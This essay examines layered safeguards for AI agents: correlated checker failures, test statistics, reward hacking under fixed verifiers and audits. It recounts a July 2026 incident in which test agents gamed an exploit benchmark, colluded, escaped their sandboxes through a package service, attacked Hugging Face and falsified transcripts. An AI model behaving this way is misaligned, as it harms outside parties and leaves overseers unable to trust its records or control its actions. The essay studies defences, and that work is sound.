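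*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a similar test for a model that checks another model's work. The test divides the checker's miss rate on the other model's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from an unrelated source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the two models tend to fail together. If a judge misses 30 percent of the agent's own exploits but only 10 percent of planted ones, the ratio is 3. The agent's exploits might be harder for any judge to spot, so the developer should also try a judge built on an unrelated model.

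Ghanem also lists what two such models may have in common and how to test for it.

| Shared feature | Possible result | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The same idea of what normal code looks like | Plant marked examples in public sources |
| Base model | Almost identical errors | Measure the ratio on known flaws |
| Training procedure and vendor | A preference for the model's own work | Hide who wrote the work, and compare vendors |
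| Tools and prompts | The same configuration flaw in every layer | Audit the settings, and plant harmless injected instructions |
| Method of checking | The same blind spots, if both methods are learned | Measure the ratio for each type of flaw |
| Standard for correct work | A mistaken specification passes every check | Ask whoever owns the requirement to review it |

Changing vendors deals with only the third row and part of the second. Ghanem points out that two organisations can meet an established software verification standard's requirements for technical, managerial and financial independence and still license the same model. Models from a common source may fail together when they build, defend and test software, but this is still a hypothesis, and Ghanem says nobody has measured it across all three roles.

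### How much a clean test proves

A test with no joint misses doesn't show that the joint failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no joint miss in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about

3 / n,

which is therefore the 95 percent upper limit. To support a claim of one in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a joint miss. A single miss raises the requirement to about 4,700.

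Twenty-nine trials without a miss are enough to show that one layer misses less than a tenth of attempts. Testing three layers separately would therefore take 87 trials, which would appear to support a combined miss rate below one in 1,000 if the layers fail independently. Testing the three layers together takes about 2,900 more trials but doesn't assume independence.

The trials also have to differ. Three thousand rewordings of one exploit may amount to little more than a single trial. If the developer instead makes 300 attempts with each of ten types of exploit, the limit is one in 1,000 for that mixture but one in 100 for each type. The looser limit applies to an attacker that concentrates on the weakest type, and the trials set no limit for types the developer did not test.

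Testing even a varied list of attempts does not put an upper limit on an optimiser's chance of success, because an optimiser keeps searching until something works. The test should therefore include determined search, for example by training a model against a copy of the stack, and count each complete search as one trial. If 30 separate searches of 10,000 attempts each all fail, another search of the same kind and size probably has less than a 10 percent chance of success. The searchers should also have more information about the layers than the developer expects an attacker to have, since an agent may practise against its own copy of a judge.

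A developer can also use repeated searches to measure how many more attempts an attacker needs because of the extra layers. The developer runs the searches against the full stack and against its strongest layer alone, then compares the average number of attempts before the first success. With ten successful searches in each group, and a constant chance of success per attempt, the ratio between the averages is uncertain by a factor of about 2.5 in either direction. Ten searches per group are therefore enough to detect a tenfold increase in attempts, but not a 50 percent increase.

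### Why the developer needs an outside reference

In a planned test, the developer knows which attempts are exploits, but in ordinary training nobody knows, and the evaluators' scores aren't enough to identify them. If four evaluators all give an answer 9 out of 10, it may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 6 and all four may have overrated it by 3 points. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can tell which is true from the scores alone, because raising the assumed quality by any amount and lowering every evaluator's assumed error by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged.

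A complete training record doesn't help either when a fixed verifier supplies the reward, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows. If the verifier gives the same rewards whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, training proceeds in the same way and leaves the same record, including the model's parameters and gradients. An alarm that relies only on this record must therefore go off equally often in both cases.

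A developer can know that some accepted answers are wrong without knowing which ones. For a given monitor and any accepted answer, some pattern of correct and wrong answers fits the record and makes the monitor wrong about that answer at least half the time. Moya and colleagues also prove that no adjustment to training based on the record alone can guarantee fewer wrong accepted answers without also losing correct ones. This result covers the usual limits on optimisation because they use only the model and the verifier.

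These are worst-case results, covering every pattern of correct answers that fits the verifier's verdicts, however implausible. A monitor that can do some arithmetic, or recognise an edited test file, uses outside information that rules out many of those patterns. The proofs are therefore consistent with the evidence that capable monitors catch some gaming, but they imply that a monitor can do so only by using information that the verifier's rewards don't contain.

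### Audits and a second reference

An audit supplies the missing information by establishing whether an accepted answer is correct. When an audit finds a wrong answer, Moya and colleagues make that answer less likely, but first they remove any part of the change that would affect how fast the verifier's acceptance rate rises. They assume the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so if acceptance rises as fast as before and accepted wrong answers become rarer, correct answers must become more common.

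The test used a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint.

| Training | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| No audits | 2.2% |
| Audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |
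| Audits of all accepted answers | 97.2% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the answers, so the reward looked excellent. However, the experiment favoured auditing because there was one obvious exploit, so each audited example was informative about the rest, and because the audits never made mistakes. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers is also a lot of work. If a training run produces a million answers and the verifier accepts half, the developer would have to audit 125,000. That is feasible for a slow, reliable program but not for people.

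Auditing may be easier if it starts early. In a simpler simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness kept improving when 10 percent of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. With 30 percent wrong, it improved and then declined, and with 50 percent, it declined throughout. A larger share of wrong answers at any moment also adds more to the pressure towards wrong answers.

An audit still needs a reliable reference to check the judges against. Mistakes in the reference can look like errors that all the judges share, which makes the panel appear worse than it is. The same can happen with the stand-in for quality in Afrin and Shihab's experiment.

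Their remedy is to use two references. The developer measures the judges' errors against each one and calculates the covariance of the two sets of measurements. The references' mistakes cancel out if they are unrelated to each other and to the judges' mistakes. For example, suppose the error in the panel's average score has a true variance of 0.5 and each reference's error has a variance of 0.3. A single reference then gives an estimate of 0.8, while two give the correct 0.5. If the references' errors have a covariance of 0.2, two references give 0.7.

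The failure is more dangerous if both references share the judges' blind spot, because the comparison then misses their common error and the panel looks better than it is. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend references that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a judge from outside the panel. In the date-conversion example, the developer could use an established date library and ask the customer to check some of the results. Comparing results with the library would expose a lookup table, but only the customer would notice that the developer had put the day before the month.

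An auditor also needs trustworthy records of what the agent did. In the July 2026 incident described below, investigators found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts examined, making it look as if the agents had run different commands. Although the falsifications were small, an auditor can't rely on an agent's own transcript alone.

### One strong layer or several weak ones

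A developer with a fixed budget may have to choose between improving one layer and adding others. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives arguments on both sides. Spreading the budget can be worthwhile because each layer gets harder to improve, different layers stop different threats, and people often overestimate how secure a single defence is. Even a layer that fails may slow an attacker or raise an alarm.

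An intelligent attacker can look for the weakest point in each layer, and a sufficiently capable one may defeat any number of weak layers with little extra effort. More layers also make the system harder to understand and create more connections to attack. OscarD gives the example of a government's hackers, against whom no number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs would be adequate.

In one reply, Chris Leong compared weak layers to a line of children in front of a tank. Another commenter, zeshen, objected to treating the question as a trade-off, arguing that people in safety engineering add barriers because even a good one can fail, and that this doesn't justify making any of them weaker. OscarD answered that limited resources force a choice.

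Both positions are reasonable, because zeshen is describing the benefit of a second barrier and OscarD its cost. Which matters more depends on how independent the layers are. Suppose the same money buys either one layer that lets through 1 percent of exploits or three that each let through 20 percent on their own. If the three are independent, only 0.8 percent of exploits get past them all, slightly fewer than with the single layer. But if the second and third layers each miss half of what reaches them, 5 percent get through. To match the single layer, they can each miss no more than about 22 percent of what reaches them, so the three have to be almost completely independent.

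If a better attacker doubles every pass probability, the strong layer lets through 2 percent and the three independent weak ones 6.4 percent.

But the strong layer may have a hole that nobody has noticed. If there is a 5 percent chance that it has one and the attacker will find it, the overall chance that an exploit passes rises from 1 percent to about 6 percent. Adding one independent layer that lets 20 percent of exploits through lowers this to about 1.2 percent. A developer who can't demonstrate independence across a whole stack may therefore do best with one strong layer and a modest second layer that works quite differently.

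### False alarms

Every layer also rejects some honest work. If three independent layers each flag 5 percent of it, together they flag

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

Ten layers would flag 40 percent of honest runs. Three layers would flag about 1,430 out of 10,000, and a reviewer who spent five minutes on each flagged run would need almost 120 hours. Layers that flag the same honest work cause fewer false alarms in total, but if they also miss the same exploits, they protect the developer less.

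To keep the total at 5 percent, the developer would have to limit each of the three layers to 1.7 percent, which usually means letting more exploits through. If the lower limit doubled an exploit's chance of passing each layer from 10 to 20 percent, one exploit in 125 would get past all three instead of one in 1,000, assuming the layers are independent.

To compare a stack fairly with its strongest layer, a developer should set both to the same total rate of false alarms. A judge that flags 5 percent of honest work might do nearly as well as a stack that flags 14 percent if the developer made it equally strict, even though it may look much weaker at 5 percent.

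### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

OpenAI had intended several kinds of separation. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, separate controls governed network access, and the agents were supposed to work alone. But the sandboxes could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages and could itself reach the internet, and many used the same login for it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, the service wasn't designed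 to keep its users' activity apart.

The package service alone could therefore defeat the agents' separation from both each other and the internet. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. On 9 July, the network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but it then got out through the package service. OpenAI had taken the service offline and fixed known weaknesses days earlier, but the agents had found others.

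Other layers were missing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the test ran without the system prompts, safety classifiers and automatic review of actions that protect its public products. OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off to measure what the models could do. It also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests.

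OpenAI estimates that the prompt and supporting software from its public products can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident. The monitors also read records of agents that weren't trying to evade detection, so the result may not hold for a model trained against the monitors.

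An alert also has to lead to action. An internal team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. In late June, a security tool raised an alarm and staff traced it to the test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. If monitors and security tools all send their alarms to the same people, they all depend on those people to respond, so they aren't fully independent.

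The incident also shows that making cheating harder isn't always safer. METR found that within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had a general method for producing the answers the test required. They kept searching for days because they believed the scorer had another layer, a check on how they had obtained the answers, and the search spread to Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI had not implemented that check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

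A developer who adds a layer should therefore consider where the additional search will take place. Giving agents an acceptable way to stop may also help. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI now plans to reward models for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely.

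Testing single agents would have missed part of the problem. METR found that the group achieved things no agent could have managed alone, often because some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. Each experiment gave the others the kind of feedback a developer might try to withhold. METR's evidence is limited because its team relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and its datasets didn't include all the relevant activity.

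### Making the case for a stack

OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls, so that agents have to get past all of them at the same time. In July, however, the agents got through the defences in stages, and what one agent discovered remained available to the others. The controls therefore also have to stop attackers from keeping partial progress.

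OpenAI is now adding separate network controls at the sandbox and in the wider computing cluster. It says an attacker who compromises one workload or supporting service should not be able to reach the internet through that failure alone. A developer can test such a claim by giving testers full control of each shared component in turn and checking which layers still work. In the July environment, a tester with control of the package service could have shown, without first finding a new weakness, that several defences depended on it.

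The results can go into a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a stack, the argument should list the layers and their separate miss rates, identify what each layer depends on, and report how the whole stack performed against a search of a stated size. It should also cover the context in which the system will run, because evidence about the safeguards in OpenAI's public products had little bearing on a test that ran without them.

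OscarD would prefer a safety case for a very capable system to rest on one strong, simple argument that people can check rather than many vague ones, but accepts that even a strong argument may have an unforeseen flaw. Several arguments can also share a flaw, for example if they all rely on the same set of test exploits.

The evidence also goes out of date. OpenAI warns that several apparently unrelated changes can combine to open a security gap, and it plans to use its own models to test its defences continuously. A developer who does this should compare the weaknesses its models find with those outside testers find, since a model may miss the same gaps as the models that helped build the defences.
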